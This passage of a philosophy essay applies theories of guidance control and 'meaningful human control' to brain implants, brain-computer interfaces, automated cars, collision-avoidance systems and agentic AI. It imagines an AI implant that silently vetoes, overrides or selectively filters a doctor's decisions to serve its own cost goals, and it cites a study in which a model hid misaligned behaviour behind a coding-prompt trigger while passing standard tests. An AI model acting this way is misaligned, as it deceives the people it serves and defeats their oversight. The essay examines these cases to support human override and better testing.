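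If the treatment works as the researchers think, counting the device as part of a woman's mechanism gives her more control, whereas counting Omar's implant took control away from him. Suppose one of the women eats a normal dinner and stops when she is full. If we leave the device out of the test, we have to imagine her without it, and she might well go on eating against her own judgement. If we hold the device fixed, she can stop when she has reason to.

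It seems reasonable to count the decision process as hers. She agreed to the device and knows what it is for. It seems to weaken a craving that had been getting in the way, rather than give her the intention to act on her judgement, as Nora's chip does. She still has to decide what to eat and when to stop.

Such a device is far from able to redirect people's decisions in general. After months of recordings from its user, it detects a change in one kind of activity in one part of her brain and gives the same kind of response each time. It can't tell whether she is about to choose soup or cake, and it can't make her choose one over the other. *Accumbens connectivity during deep-brain stimulation differentiates loss of control* (2023) describes the ideal system as one that identifies the onset of loss of control and intervenes at the right moment. Even that system would address only one kind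 of episode, whereas Black would have to recognise a decision to vote for Carter and replace it with a decision to vote for Reagan.

### Acting through a brain-computer interface

With a brain-computer interface (BCI), the question of what belongs to the person arises at a later stage, between deciding and moving. A BCI records brain activity and uses it to control something, such as a robotic arm, a wheelchair or a cursor. Miller's *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a neuroscientist with advanced motor neurone disease who uses one to write papers and grant proposals. "I couldn't run my lab without BCI," he wrote. It would be perverse to deny him credit for his grants because a machine typed the proposals.

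Accidents are harder to judge. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020), in *When Thinking is Doing*, compare two men who each punch someone during an argument and then say they didn't mean to. Sam uses his own arm, and we would normally hold him responsible. Bob uses a robotic arm that he controls by vividly imagining a movement, while an algorithm works out from his brain activity what he intends. We can't dismiss his excuse as quickly, because he may have imagined the punch involuntarily, or the algorithm may have mistaken other brain activity for a command.

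Rainey and colleagues think this problem will be hard to eliminate, because nobody knows exactly what happens in the brain when a person goes from having a plan to carrying it out. For example, someone can intend to make coffee but not get up to do it for another hour. A device that could not recognise when the person gets up might act too soon.

Limited control seems to make Bob less responsible, but he knows his control is limited, so using the arm in a heated argument might be reckless. Rainey and colleagues think it matters whether someone needs a device or uses it for recreation. They would generally treat acts performed through these interfaces like any others, and they want the law to stop defining action as a willed bodily movement.

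Others hold users more strictly to account. According to *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (2017), some ethicists compare a user's responsibility for unintended actions to a driver's responsibility for a car or an owner's for a dog. The review also cites a survey in which most researchers in the field agreed that users are responsible for what they do and say through their devices.

Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, rejects the idea that we must know whether a device decoded a person's intentions correctly before we can judge whether that person is culpable. He thinks we should judge users of these devices as we judge people who use ordinary complex tools. This suggests asking Bob the kinds of questions we would ask a driver after a crash, such as whether he knew the arm was unreliable and what precautions he took.

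The comparison with tools is helpful, but cars don't respond to plans that the driver hasn't yet tried to carry out. In one of Miller's cases, Barry, who has prosthetic arms, is standing on a skyscraper with his business rival and forms a plan to push him off on some future occasion. The arms' interface wrongly classifies this plan as an intention to act now, and the arms push the rival to his death. Terry, who has ordinary arms, forms the same plan but has a crisis of conscience moments later and abandons it. Barry would also have abandoned his plan if he had had time.

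It seems unfair to blame Barry more than Terry because of a fault Barry couldn't control. But Barry knew that such faults were possible, and Miller compares him to a driver who can't afford to repair his faulty steering and kills a pedestrian when the car veers. The driver plausibly deserves punishment. One response is that Barry could have avoided the death by not forming the plan. He could have, but blaming him for that reason would make him answerable for a passing thought in a way that Terry is not.

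Fischer and Ravizza's test gives no clear answer about Barry. His process was responsive to some reasons, since he would not have formed the plan if he had seen no advantage in it. But it could not respond to a reason not to push his rival *at that moment*, such as the presence of a witness. It is probably best to say that he guided the planning but not the push. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* (2025) addresses the related question of whether every visible movement made through an interface is the user's intentional action. It draws on Mele's view that a movement is an intentional action only if the person's intention accurately represents it and the person controls how it is carried out, and Barry's push meets neither requirement.

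### Speech

Interfaces that produce speech raise a further difficulty, because the software may help to choose the words. Rainey imagines someone using such a device at a conference. During a long talk, they think "when will this end?" and the device says it aloud. In one version, the thought pops into their head. In another, they think it deliberately but don't mean to say it.

Rainey concludes that users of speech devices need both guidance control and a form of regulative control to be responsible for the device's speech. They must be able to prevent an utterance as well as cause it, and to clarify afterwards what they meant or that the software contributed something they would not have said. He proposes letting users hear the words privately and veto them before the device speaks.

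However, he treats guidance control in these cases as little more than causing the device to operate, while Fischer and Ravizza require more than causation. Neither version of the conference guest has guidance control over the remark, because neither decided to make it. The examples therefore don't show that responsibility requires regulative control.

The veto is still a good idea. It gives users the power to do otherwise, and it may also give them guidance control that they would lack without it. If they hear the words first, consider them and let them through, the remark comes from their own decision to say it, even if the software supplied some of the wording. But a user trying to keep up with a fast conversation might not have time to consider the words and might approve nearly everything, and then the veto would do much less to make the words their own.

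## Can guidance control set a standard for human control of AI systems?

A veto gives people little control if they have no time to use it. The same problem arises with weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and within a year it was a central theme of United Nations talks, as Liu and Xu recount in *Human-controllable AI* (2025). But nobody had defined the phrase in detail, so it was little help to engineers and lawmakers.

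Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing account by adapting guidance control. They argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough for control. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on helps to cause every attack, but has too little information to control any of them. They propose treating the machine as part of the process through which people decide and act. Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's head. If the process can also include sensors, software and several people, we can ask whether the whole process responds to reasons, and whose process it is.

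### From reasons-responsiveness to tracking

The *tracking* condition replaces reasons-responsiveness. A system meets it if its behaviour varies with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which you know something only if you would not have believed it if it were false. Suppose a commander wants to call off an attack if children are at the target. Her weapon tracks her reasons only if it would detect any children there, would not report children who were absent, and would behave differently if her reasons changed.

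A system can have a good record without meeting the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Unlike the original condition, tracking allows the reasons and the behaviour to belong to different parties, and the person whose reasons matter may be a designer or a legislator. For example, a self-driving car should obey the speed limit even if its owner would rather it didn't. Tracking also demands more than Fischer and Ravizza's condition, which a single possible reaction to reasons can satisfy. A weapon that detected the children and fired anyway would not be tracking the commander's reasons, even if it would have held fire on some other occasion. How reliably a system must track reasons depends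 on its purpose.

Engineers can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may pass the test on a road without them. But we would not say that Fred, the agoraphobic, had become more responsive to reasons because his friends held the funeral in his living room.

### From ownership to tracing

The *tracing* condition replaces ownership. It requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. This keeps much of what Fischer and Ravizza mean by taking responsibility, but it also requires technical understanding, and the person who has it need not operate the machine.

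The word "tracing" comes from cases like that of the drunk man who hits someone, where the man's responsibility goes back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people. Airliners have collision-avoidance systems that swerve faster than a pilot could, and pilots normally defer to them. A crash may be the pilot's responsibility if he failed to check beforehand that the system would let him do his duty, or the designers' if he checked properly and they had overlooked something.

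The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this leaves a responsibility gap. Eshleman's objection about the negligent landlord applies here too, since the programmers' failure to see themselves as responsible may be part of what they did wrong. The tracing condition is easier to defend as a rule for deciding which systems to deploy than for deciding whom to excuse afterwards.

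### A driver who can take over at any time

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a partly automated car that can usually complete a trip by itself. The driver may take her hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. An alarm sounds if the car needs her to take over, and the manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much the car can do alone.

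Suppose Leila is driving this car and can take control at any moment by braking or turning the wheel. After forty uneventful minutes, the car fails to detect a motorcyclist and drifts towards him. The alarm does not sound because the software has not detected a hazard, and Leila notices the motorcyclist too late to avoid hitting him.

The car fails the tracking condition, since it would have taken the same path whether or not the motorcyclist was there. It may also fail the tracing condition. Leila knows she is legally responsible, but the advertising has led her to overestimate the car. The engineers know its weaknesses but expect drivers to make up for them. Leila could have steered away, but she didn't know she needed to, so by Pereboom's criterion this was hardly a robust alternative.

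In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a similar position in a simulator. On every automated trip, the car headed for a motorcycle without warning, and the driver could avoid it only by steering. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the other, the automation steered until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over.

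Drivers reacted more than one standard deviation faster when they shared the steering, although the researchers detected the start of a reaction differently in the two modes. Slower reactions went with higher ratings of control, after allowing for the steering mode and the other measures, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The participants were few, young and mostly from one university, so George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. The participants also knew that the automation might fail, whereas Leila had largely stopped expecting it to. Still, the results suggest that we can't find out whether drivers have control just by asking them.

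It may be hard to keep someone like Leila alert. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) proposes that human operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, a car that feels safe will tend to weaken its driver's sense of responsibility.

### Four properties to design for

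Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues used tracking and tracing to derive four properties that are more practical. They applied these properties to the car and to hiring software that scores recorded interviews by the applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice.

| Property | Partly automated car | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| The system stays within situations where it can and *ought to* operate | Designers weigh safety, travel time and older people's independence | The employer weighs reducing discrimination against applicants' freedom to present themselves |
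| People and software have compatible pictures of the task and each other | Both have the same picture of who is steering | Everyone means the same by "competence" |
| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility calls for | The driver has time, skill and attention to take over | The manager assesses candidates and doesn't just sign off a list |
| Explicit links connect the system's actions to people aware of their responsibility | Records lead from a crash back to design and driving decisions | Records show who set the pass mark |

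The third property explains what is wrong with Leila's override. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Leila has the authority to take over but not always the ability.

The same property also requires a reasonable way to overrule the machine. Neither guidance control nor the definitions of tracking and tracing include this requirement. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have brought back something like regulative control in translating the philosophy into engineering.

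### Which reasons, and whose?

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is what someone acts on, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Several writers on meaningful human control had told engineers to track people's intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons.

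Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake. An addict responds to her desire for the drug, but she lacks control because she can't act on the good reasons to stop. Fischer and Ravizza must therefore have normative reasons in mind. An account that relies on theirs for its plausibility should also require systems to track normative reasons.

This reading poses a problem for one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own cases, in which a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows can't comply with the laws of war. They say that the weapon tracks her reasons, though these are bad, and that she is plainly culpable. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon doesn't seem to track the relevant reasons. One solution is to test the commander and the weapon together. If she could have recognised the reasons against the attack and called it off, the whole process was responsive to them in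 Fischer and Ravizza's sense, even though she ignored them.

Normative reasons also create a difficulty about whose control it is. Veluwenkamp's argument goes roughly like this:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. According to its supporters, tracking plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the ones in control.
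3. If every reason holds for everyone alike, tracking can't single anyone out.
4. So the account is incompatible with the view that every reason holds for everyone alike.

If a car slows down near a school because a child might run out, it is responding to a reason that the driver, engineer and legislator all share. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are shared in this way. Others think some reasons belong to particular people, such as my reason to visit someone because she is *my* mother.

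Supporters could deny that all reasons are shared, or return to motivating reasons and look for a different philosophical foundation. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to determine whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts. This seems a small loss, because the original theory had only one candidate agent and so never needed reasons-responsiveness to determine whose action it was.

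*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies a similar approach to philosophers who write with AI. It makes tracing the "operative condition", and the test is whether the author understood what the software produced and endorses it as their own contribution. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) keeps both conditions, but holds that tracing fails if one can't understand how the system's behaviour unfolds. This looks stricter than the original condition, since a commander could know what a weapon will do without knowing how its software works.

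*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns teams of people and robot swarms, distinguishes two kinds of tracking. World-tracking means representing the relevant facts accurately enough for the task. Reason-tracking means responding to the values, purposes and changing instructions of "responsible humans". Leila's car failed at world-tracking. But the definition of reason-tracking assumes we already know who the responsible humans are, so it can't help us identify them.

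### Setting the reasons in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues reply to Veluwenkamp more directly in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). In their example, an AI agent handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It deals with dozens of items an hour, so she would gain little from it if she had to approve each one. Instead she writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back to her. She later inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

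Inspection matters because the agent may have a good reason for each decision and still go wrong overall. Over a week, it might decline several meetings because the slots were taken, and most of those meetings might be with students. The agent would have responded to the reasons in each case, but not to her broader commitment to supervising her students.

Baum and colleagues answer Veluwenkamp by tying reasons to roles. The group leader has a reason to make time for these students because she is their supervisor. Even if that reason ultimately rests on something that matters to everyone, it bears on her agenda because of her role. We could test this by supposing that a colleague takes over the supervision. An agent that tracks her reasons should then stop giving the students priority in her diary, even though they still need as much help.

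This works less well when people share a role. If two supervisors have the same duties to the same student, the agent's behaviour fits both sets of reasons equally well. It would help to ask whose changes to the agenda the agent would follow, but that is a question about authority. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person in charge.

They also change what that person is responsible for. If the agent sends a confidential draft to the wrong person, the group leader owes an explanation, even if she wrote a good agenda and could not have foreseen the mistake. They call this strict answerability and distinguish it from being to blame. It ensures that somebody must answer for the harm, but it doesn't show that she had guidance control over that message.

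### Is responsiveness enough without an override?

Liu and Xu think that people must have the final say over crucial decisions. If a doctor disagrees with a diagnostic system and the software prevents her correction from taking effect, they say, this undermines the core of meaningful human control. They would still let AI handle low-risk, routine tasks on its own. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly holds that a role in a software company has control only if it comes with an effective way to intervene.

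Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that a human must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Collision avoidance is perhaps the best example in support of their position. A pilot who relies on a well-tested system may have more influence over whether the plane lands safely than one who insists on steering it himself. Sally's turn in the dual-control car also seems to support their position.

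But Sally steers her car by her own reasoning, while a person whom a machine serves perfectly may not be reasoning about the matter at all. If the kind master in Pettit's example always did what his slave had most reason to want, he would be tracking the slave's reasons, but the slave would not be in control. The tracing condition requires a human who understands the system and answers for it, but that human could be a designer whom the user has never met. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control without being under the control of the person using it.

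Baum and colleagues take a middle position. The group leader doesn't supervise each message, but she can rewrite the agenda, and the agent must call her in under conditions she has set. She can therefore change what the agent does next, but not always what it is doing now. Her control also depends on the agent calling her when those conditions are met. Leila's alarm failed because it relied on the same software that had missed the motorcyclist, so a separate monitor would be safer.

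Some power to change the system's course seems necessary whenever people's reasons may change while it is running. The system needs information about the change, and an instruction is usually the best evidence. On the motivating reading of "reasons", a car that ignores its passenger's considered request to stop is no longer tracking her reasons. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the car might still be tracking the relevant reasons, because if she has misjudged the traffic and stopping would cause a crash, those reasons favour driving on.

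That is a good argument for letting a car refuse some requests, but it is also why tracking normative reasons can't replace an override. The car may be wrong about whether it or the passenger has misjudged the traffic. If it is, a passenger who can't overrule it can't correct the mistake, however well the car was designed to respond to reasons.

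## Who is in control when an AI partner could redirect a person but does not?

Some fighter jets already carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over when the jet is about to hit the ground, steers it clear, and then returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for a US Air Force magazine, describes a student who passed out during a turn of more than 8 G (eight times normal gravity). Within seconds, his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to less than 4,400 feet. Then it rolled upright and climbed. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, couldn't tell whether the student had woken up in time or the system had taken over. He found out after the flight from a recording of the student's cockpit display.

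The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a warning, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G. Its designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and they can switch the system off if it annoys them.

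*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains how the developers decided when the system should act. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. This showed how long the system had to wait to avoid being a nuisance to pilots. After that point, it has a short time to act before the aircraft can no longer clear the ground.

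According to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the manufacturer credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. What counts as a save isn't always obvious. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin, which lacked some of the data it normally analyses, counts only one. In one of the disputed incidents, the system only sounded an alert, and the disoriented pilot pulled up. He might have hit the water without the alert, but he guided the recovery. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a mixed case, in which a student regained consciousness while the system was pulling up and then pulled harder himself.

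On nearly all flights the system does nothing, and the pilot guides the aircraft just as he would without it. He also has regulative control over almost everything that matters to him, such as which valley to fly through and when to climb. The system responds to the aircraft's path, so it doesn't have to predict his decisions or interfere with his brain. Control is harder to assign when a machine can both predict a person's decisions and interfere with their brain.

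### Ana and the AI

Suppose Ana is a hospital doctor with a brain implant connected to an AI. The AI can predict what she is about to prescribe and change her decision without her noticing. No existing implant comes close to doing this. Ana wants whatever is best for each patient, while in most versions of the story the AI's goal is to keep drug spending down. Her patient today could get a cheap drug or an expensive one, and in every version he gets the cheap one.

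Ana's case does not come from the literature. The verdicts in the table result from applying Fischer and Ravizza's theory to it, and the two philosophers might not accept every verdict.

| Version | What the AI does | Who guides the prescription | Who has regulative control over the drug | Who is responsible | Whose goals the outcome serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety net | Would act only to prevent a fatal error | Ana | Ana, except for fatal choices | Ana | Ana's |
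| Silent veto | Would act if she chose the expensive drug | Ana | The AI | Ana | Both |
| Override | Replaces her decision | Not Ana | The AI | Not Ana | The AI's |
| Filter | Never overrides her, but selects what she reads | Ana, using selected evidence | Ana in principle, the AI in practice | Ana, but she has an excuse | The AI's |
| Known veto | Would act as in the silent veto, and she knows it | Ana, within limits she expects | The AI | Depends on why she chose the drug | The AI's, and perhaps Ana's |

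The safety net is most like Auto GCAS. Ana prescribes the cheap drug because it has fewer side effects, and she could have prescribed the expensive one or nothing. If the AI checked only the prescription she had written, as the aircraft system checks only the flight path, she could even decide on a fatal dose, but the patient would never receive it.

With the silent veto, Ana is in the same position as Frankfurt's Jones. She again chooses the cheap drug for its side effects, so the AI does not intervene. On Fischer's view she is responsible for prescribing it, although she could not have prescribed the other. Whether she is also responsible for *not* prescribing the other depends on how we treat omissions like John's. The AI has the power to bring about either result. This serves both sets of goals, but only because they happen to favour the same drug for this patient.

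That is unlikely to last, because sooner or later a patient will need the expensive drug and a conscientious doctor will decide to prescribe it. In the override version, Ana starts to decide on the expensive drug for such a patient, and the AI makes her decide on the cheap one. The decision doesn't come from her practical reasoning, so she doesn't guide it and isn't responsible for it. Responsibility falls on the people who installed the AI or gave it its goals, and perhaps on the AI too, if it is the kind of thing that can be responsible.

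Ana can't tell the silent veto from the override, because in both it seems to her that she made the decision. A colleague watching her couldn't tell either. The flying instructor also couldn't tell who had pulled his student's jet out of its dive, but he could check a recording. Unless the AI keeps a similar record, Ana may blame herself for prescriptions that weren't hers, or defend them.

The filter works differently, since the AI leaves Ana's decision alone. Again the patient would do better on the expensive drug, but the AI shows her only the trials that favour the cheap one. She deliberates for herself and reasons well from what she reads, and she would have chosen differently if she had seen the missing trials. So she seems to have guidance control, and her ignorance excuses her. Nobody would have stopped her from prescribing the expensive drug, but like Leila in her partly automated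 car, she didn't know she needed to do anything different.

She may lack even guidance control if everything she reads comes through the AI. Whether she does depends on the earlier question of where a person's mechanism ends. If we count the filter as part of her mechanism, she has a blind spot like Tony's, because no evidence for an expensive drug could lead her to recognise a reason to prescribe it. If we count it as part of her surroundings, she reasons well but is being misled.

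The filter is part of the actual sequence wherever we draw that line, because it helped produce the prescription. The unused veto contributed nothing to it. An AI that has never overridden anyone may therefore have influenced many more decisions than an AI with an unused power to override every decision.

The veto can also influence Ana without being used. Once she has learned that the AI blocks expensive drugs, she gradually stops considering them. If she prescribes the cheap drug *only* because she can't prescribe the other, she is not responsible for it under Frankfurt's principle. If she would have chosen it anyway, she is responsible, and the outcome serves her goals as well as the AI's. After a year of adapting, she may not know which is true. She might also be responsible for something else, such as failing to report the AI or to send patients to another hospital.

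People can also adapt to a safety net. Auto GCAS displays two arrows that move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system would take over. Test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that the arrows helped them anticipate the takeover. The researchers point out that pilots who know how close they are to the ground might take greater risks, though they don't report seeing this happen. Similarly, if Ana knew that the AI would catch any fatal dose, she might check her calculations less carefully. The AI would still let through a dose that damaged someone's kidneys without killing them, and she would be responsible for that.

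### Who governs the pair?

Suppose the silent veto has been in place for a year and the AI has never used it. One could argue that Ana governs the pair, because her reasoning has produced every prescription. We could explain why a patient received a certain drug by describing Ana's diagnosis and how she weighed the side effects, without mentioning the AI.

One could also argue that the AI governs the pair, because Ana's reasoning takes effect only when it leads to a prescription the AI will allow. On this view, she is like an official whose recommendations the minister has always accepted because they matched what the minister wanted.

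Both arguments start from something true, but governing a pair is different from being responsible for an act. Responsibility for an act depends on how the act came about, which is why Fischer can ignore an intervener who did nothing. Who governs a pair also depends on what the pair *would* do if the people involved wanted something else. The AI would act in many of those situations, so we can't leave it out.

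A simple test is to change one party's goals, keep the other's the same, and see whether the patient gets a different drug. Suppose Ana would prescribe the cheap drug for a patient. We could first change her goals so that she cares most about a quick recovery, for which the expensive drug is better. We could then restore her original goals and change the AI's goal to increasing sales of the expensive drug.

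| Version | If Ana's goals change | If the AI's goals change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety net | Expensive drug | Cheap drug, if the AI can still act only on fatal errors |
| Silent veto | Cheap drug | Expensive drug |
| Filter | Probably the cheap drug | Probably the expensive drug |
| Known veto | Cheap drug, unless she finds a way round the AI | Expensive drug |

The outcome follows Ana's goals in the safety net version. In the other versions it mostly follows the AI's goals, although Ana's reasoning produced the original prescription in all of them. So she can guide every one of the pair's acts without governing the pair. This conclusion is less certain for the filter version because a colleague might tell her about the missing trials.

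Someone who thinks Ana governs could reply that everybody works within limits. Most hospitals have a list of approved drugs, and we don't say that the committee that writes the list makes the doctors' decisions. This is a fair point, and it suggests that governing comes in degrees. Ana governs most of what the pair does if the AI would block one drug in ten, but very little if it would block nine in ten. As the dispatcher example showed, the override rate might be the same in both cases.

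The entry for the safety net also depends on what stops the AI from doing more. If the AI could change any of Ana's decisions but its only goal in intervening is to prevent deaths, a change in its goals could suddenly turn the safety net into a veto. Ana would then govern the pair only as long as the AI's goals stayed the same, and Pettit would say that the AI already dominates her.

Auto GCAS pilots are in a better position than Ana because the system's tasks are narrow and they can switch it off. According to Popular Science, F-22 pilots also choose the minimum altitude that the system enforces, so they set part of its trigger. If Ana could set the AI's trigger and the AI could not change it, the limits on her decisions would be partly her own.

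The test gives a less clear answer if the AI's only goal is to give Ana whatever she wants. The prescription would then change if either her goals or the AI's changed. However, Ana's influence depends on the AI continuing to want to serve her, while the AI's influence doesn't depend on her in the same way unless she can change its goals or disconnect it. If an obedient AI has unlimited power over her decisions, she is in charge only day to day.

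### Does the AI answer for standing by?

Suppose Ana misreads a chart and prescribes a cheap drug that will permanently damage a patient's hearing. Her AI partner foresees this and could change her decision, but it does nothing because the drug is cheap. We would blame a human colleague who did the same, but to blame the AI, we would have to think that it had a choice.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that some AI systems could have one. On his account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

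- It is an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action that it could take.
- It has causal control, because those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

List thinks we should ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than any other approach. A chess computer doesn't qualify, because saying that it goes from one board position to the next by a fixed rule explains its behaviour just as well as saying that it chooses the best move. Auto GCAS seems similar, since we can explain what it does by saying that it compares a flight path with a map and pulls up at a certain threshold. Ana's AI, which works out what she will decide and how this will affect its goals, would be much harder to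 explain without treating it as an agent.

One objection is that a computer program may be deterministic, in which case the AI could only have stood by. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. The exact state of the AI's circuits may allow only one next step, but a coarser description, in terms of what the AI believes and wants, may be compatible with both intervening and standing by. List thinks the coarser level is the relevant one for free will. An incompatibilist will probably object that the AI is still in some exact state, which settles what it will do.

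On List's view, having goals that strongly favour inaction also wouldn't make the AI unable to intervene. He discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other than maintain his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. Likewise, an AI that cares only about spending could have spared the patient's hearing, though it had no motive to.

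List defines causal control with two conditionals. The AI satisfies them if it would have intervened had it not intended to leave the prescription alone, and if it would also hold back in similar situations when it had the same intention. List states the test for actions, but there seems to be no reason it shouldn't work for a deliberate failure to act.

Whether this failure was deliberate depends on what the AI was doing at the time. List compares systems that wait "on standby" for a prompt to hibernating animals, whose agency is temporarily dormant. If Ana's AI became active only when she chose an expensive drug, its inactivity in this case would not be a choice. But the AI examined this prescription, foresaw the damage and let the prescription through.

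Even so, the AI might not be morally responsible. List holds that responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought. He gives the example of great apes, which plausibly have free will but largely lack this capacity. If the AI can predict hearing loss but can't recognize it as a reason to act, it is in a similar position. The people who gave it the power to intervene and told it to consider only money would then have to answer for its failure to intervene. If the AI can understand such reasons, it may be responsible as well. None of this excuses Ana for misreading the chart, since two parties can be responsible for the same harm.

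List thinks free will requires alternatives, which has an awkward implication for the silent veto. If the AI's readiness to intervene means that Ana could decide on only one drug, then the AI may have free will over the prescription when she does not. List could reply that we still best explain her decision as a choice between two drugs, since he argues for alternatives this way elsewhere. But then she would have an alternative that she could never have taken. Fischer's theory avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require alternatives.

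### What an idle record leaves untested

If the AI has left 1,000 of Ana's prescriptions alone, that record is fairly good evidence against frequent overrides but weak evidence against rare ones, so it does not establish that the AI is harmless. Suppose the AI had the same, independent chance of overriding each prescription. If that chance were 3 in 1,000, the probability of no overrides in 1,000 prescriptions would be about 5 per cent. If it were 1 in 1,000, the probability would be about 37 per cent.

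Developers have the same problem when they test AI models before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how to estimate a new model's behaviour by having it continue existing conversations. In the paper's example, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance of seeing it would be a little under 10 per cent.) Developers could run more conversations, or deliberately include more of the risky ones and correct for this afterwards. But neither would be enough if a new model could do things that the old conversations gave it no opportunity to do.

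This last difficulty is the more serious one for Ana. The calculation assumes that her next prescription will be like the previous 1,000. If none of those patients needed an expensive drug, the record contains no test of the silent veto, and adding 10,000 similar patients wouldn't change that.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a clean record was misleading. The researchers took a version of the language model GPT-4.1 that had learned to behave badly and trained it further on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but it gave a substantial number of them when the researchers put coding instructions before the questions. Other prompts related to coding also produced more misaligned answers than the standard test did, so the effect didn't depend on one exact phrase.

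These were written answers from a model the researchers had set up for the purpose, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary AI systems have hidden triggers, or whether an AI like Ana's would have one. But they show that a model can pass a standard test perfectly and still behave badly in circumstances the test didn't cover.

According to Shapiro, testers triggered Auto GCAS 1,670 times in 103 flights, and it worked every time. Uneventful flights are good evidence that the system doesn't interfere when it shouldn't, but only the triggered recoveries showed that it could save an aircraft. To find out how Ana's AI would respond to decisions that frustrate its goals, we would similarly have to test it on simulated ones, with prompts and patients as varied as those it will encounter at work. These tests would still miss triggers that nobody had thought of.

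### Would merging with AI keep people in control?

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has argued that people should merge with AI to avoid being left behind. Merging might also seem to keep humans in control, because no separate machine would be left to take over.

Ana has merged with an AI about as closely as anyone could. It is connected to her brain, and whatever the pair decides feels to her like her own decision. With the safety net, she remains in control of nearly everything she cares about. With the silent veto, the connection is just as close, but the pair does what she wants only when the AI wants it too. So we can't tell from the closeness of the connection whose goals will prevail.

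A supporter of merging could say that Ana and the AI have become a single agent, which is in control. List's account allows for something like this, since he thinks corporations and other organised groups can be agents with free will. However, a company can be in full control of its factories even when most of its employees have no say in what it does. If Ana and the AI form a single agent, we still have to ask how much of what that agent does depends on her.

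The claim that merging with AI keeps people in control is unclear without saying which kind of control is meant. It could mean only that human reasoning will continue to produce human actions, which could be true even if everyone had an AI in their head that was able to override them but never did. For people to be able to change what happens when their goals change, each person would need a secure way to disconnect the AI or alter the conditions under which it intervenes.
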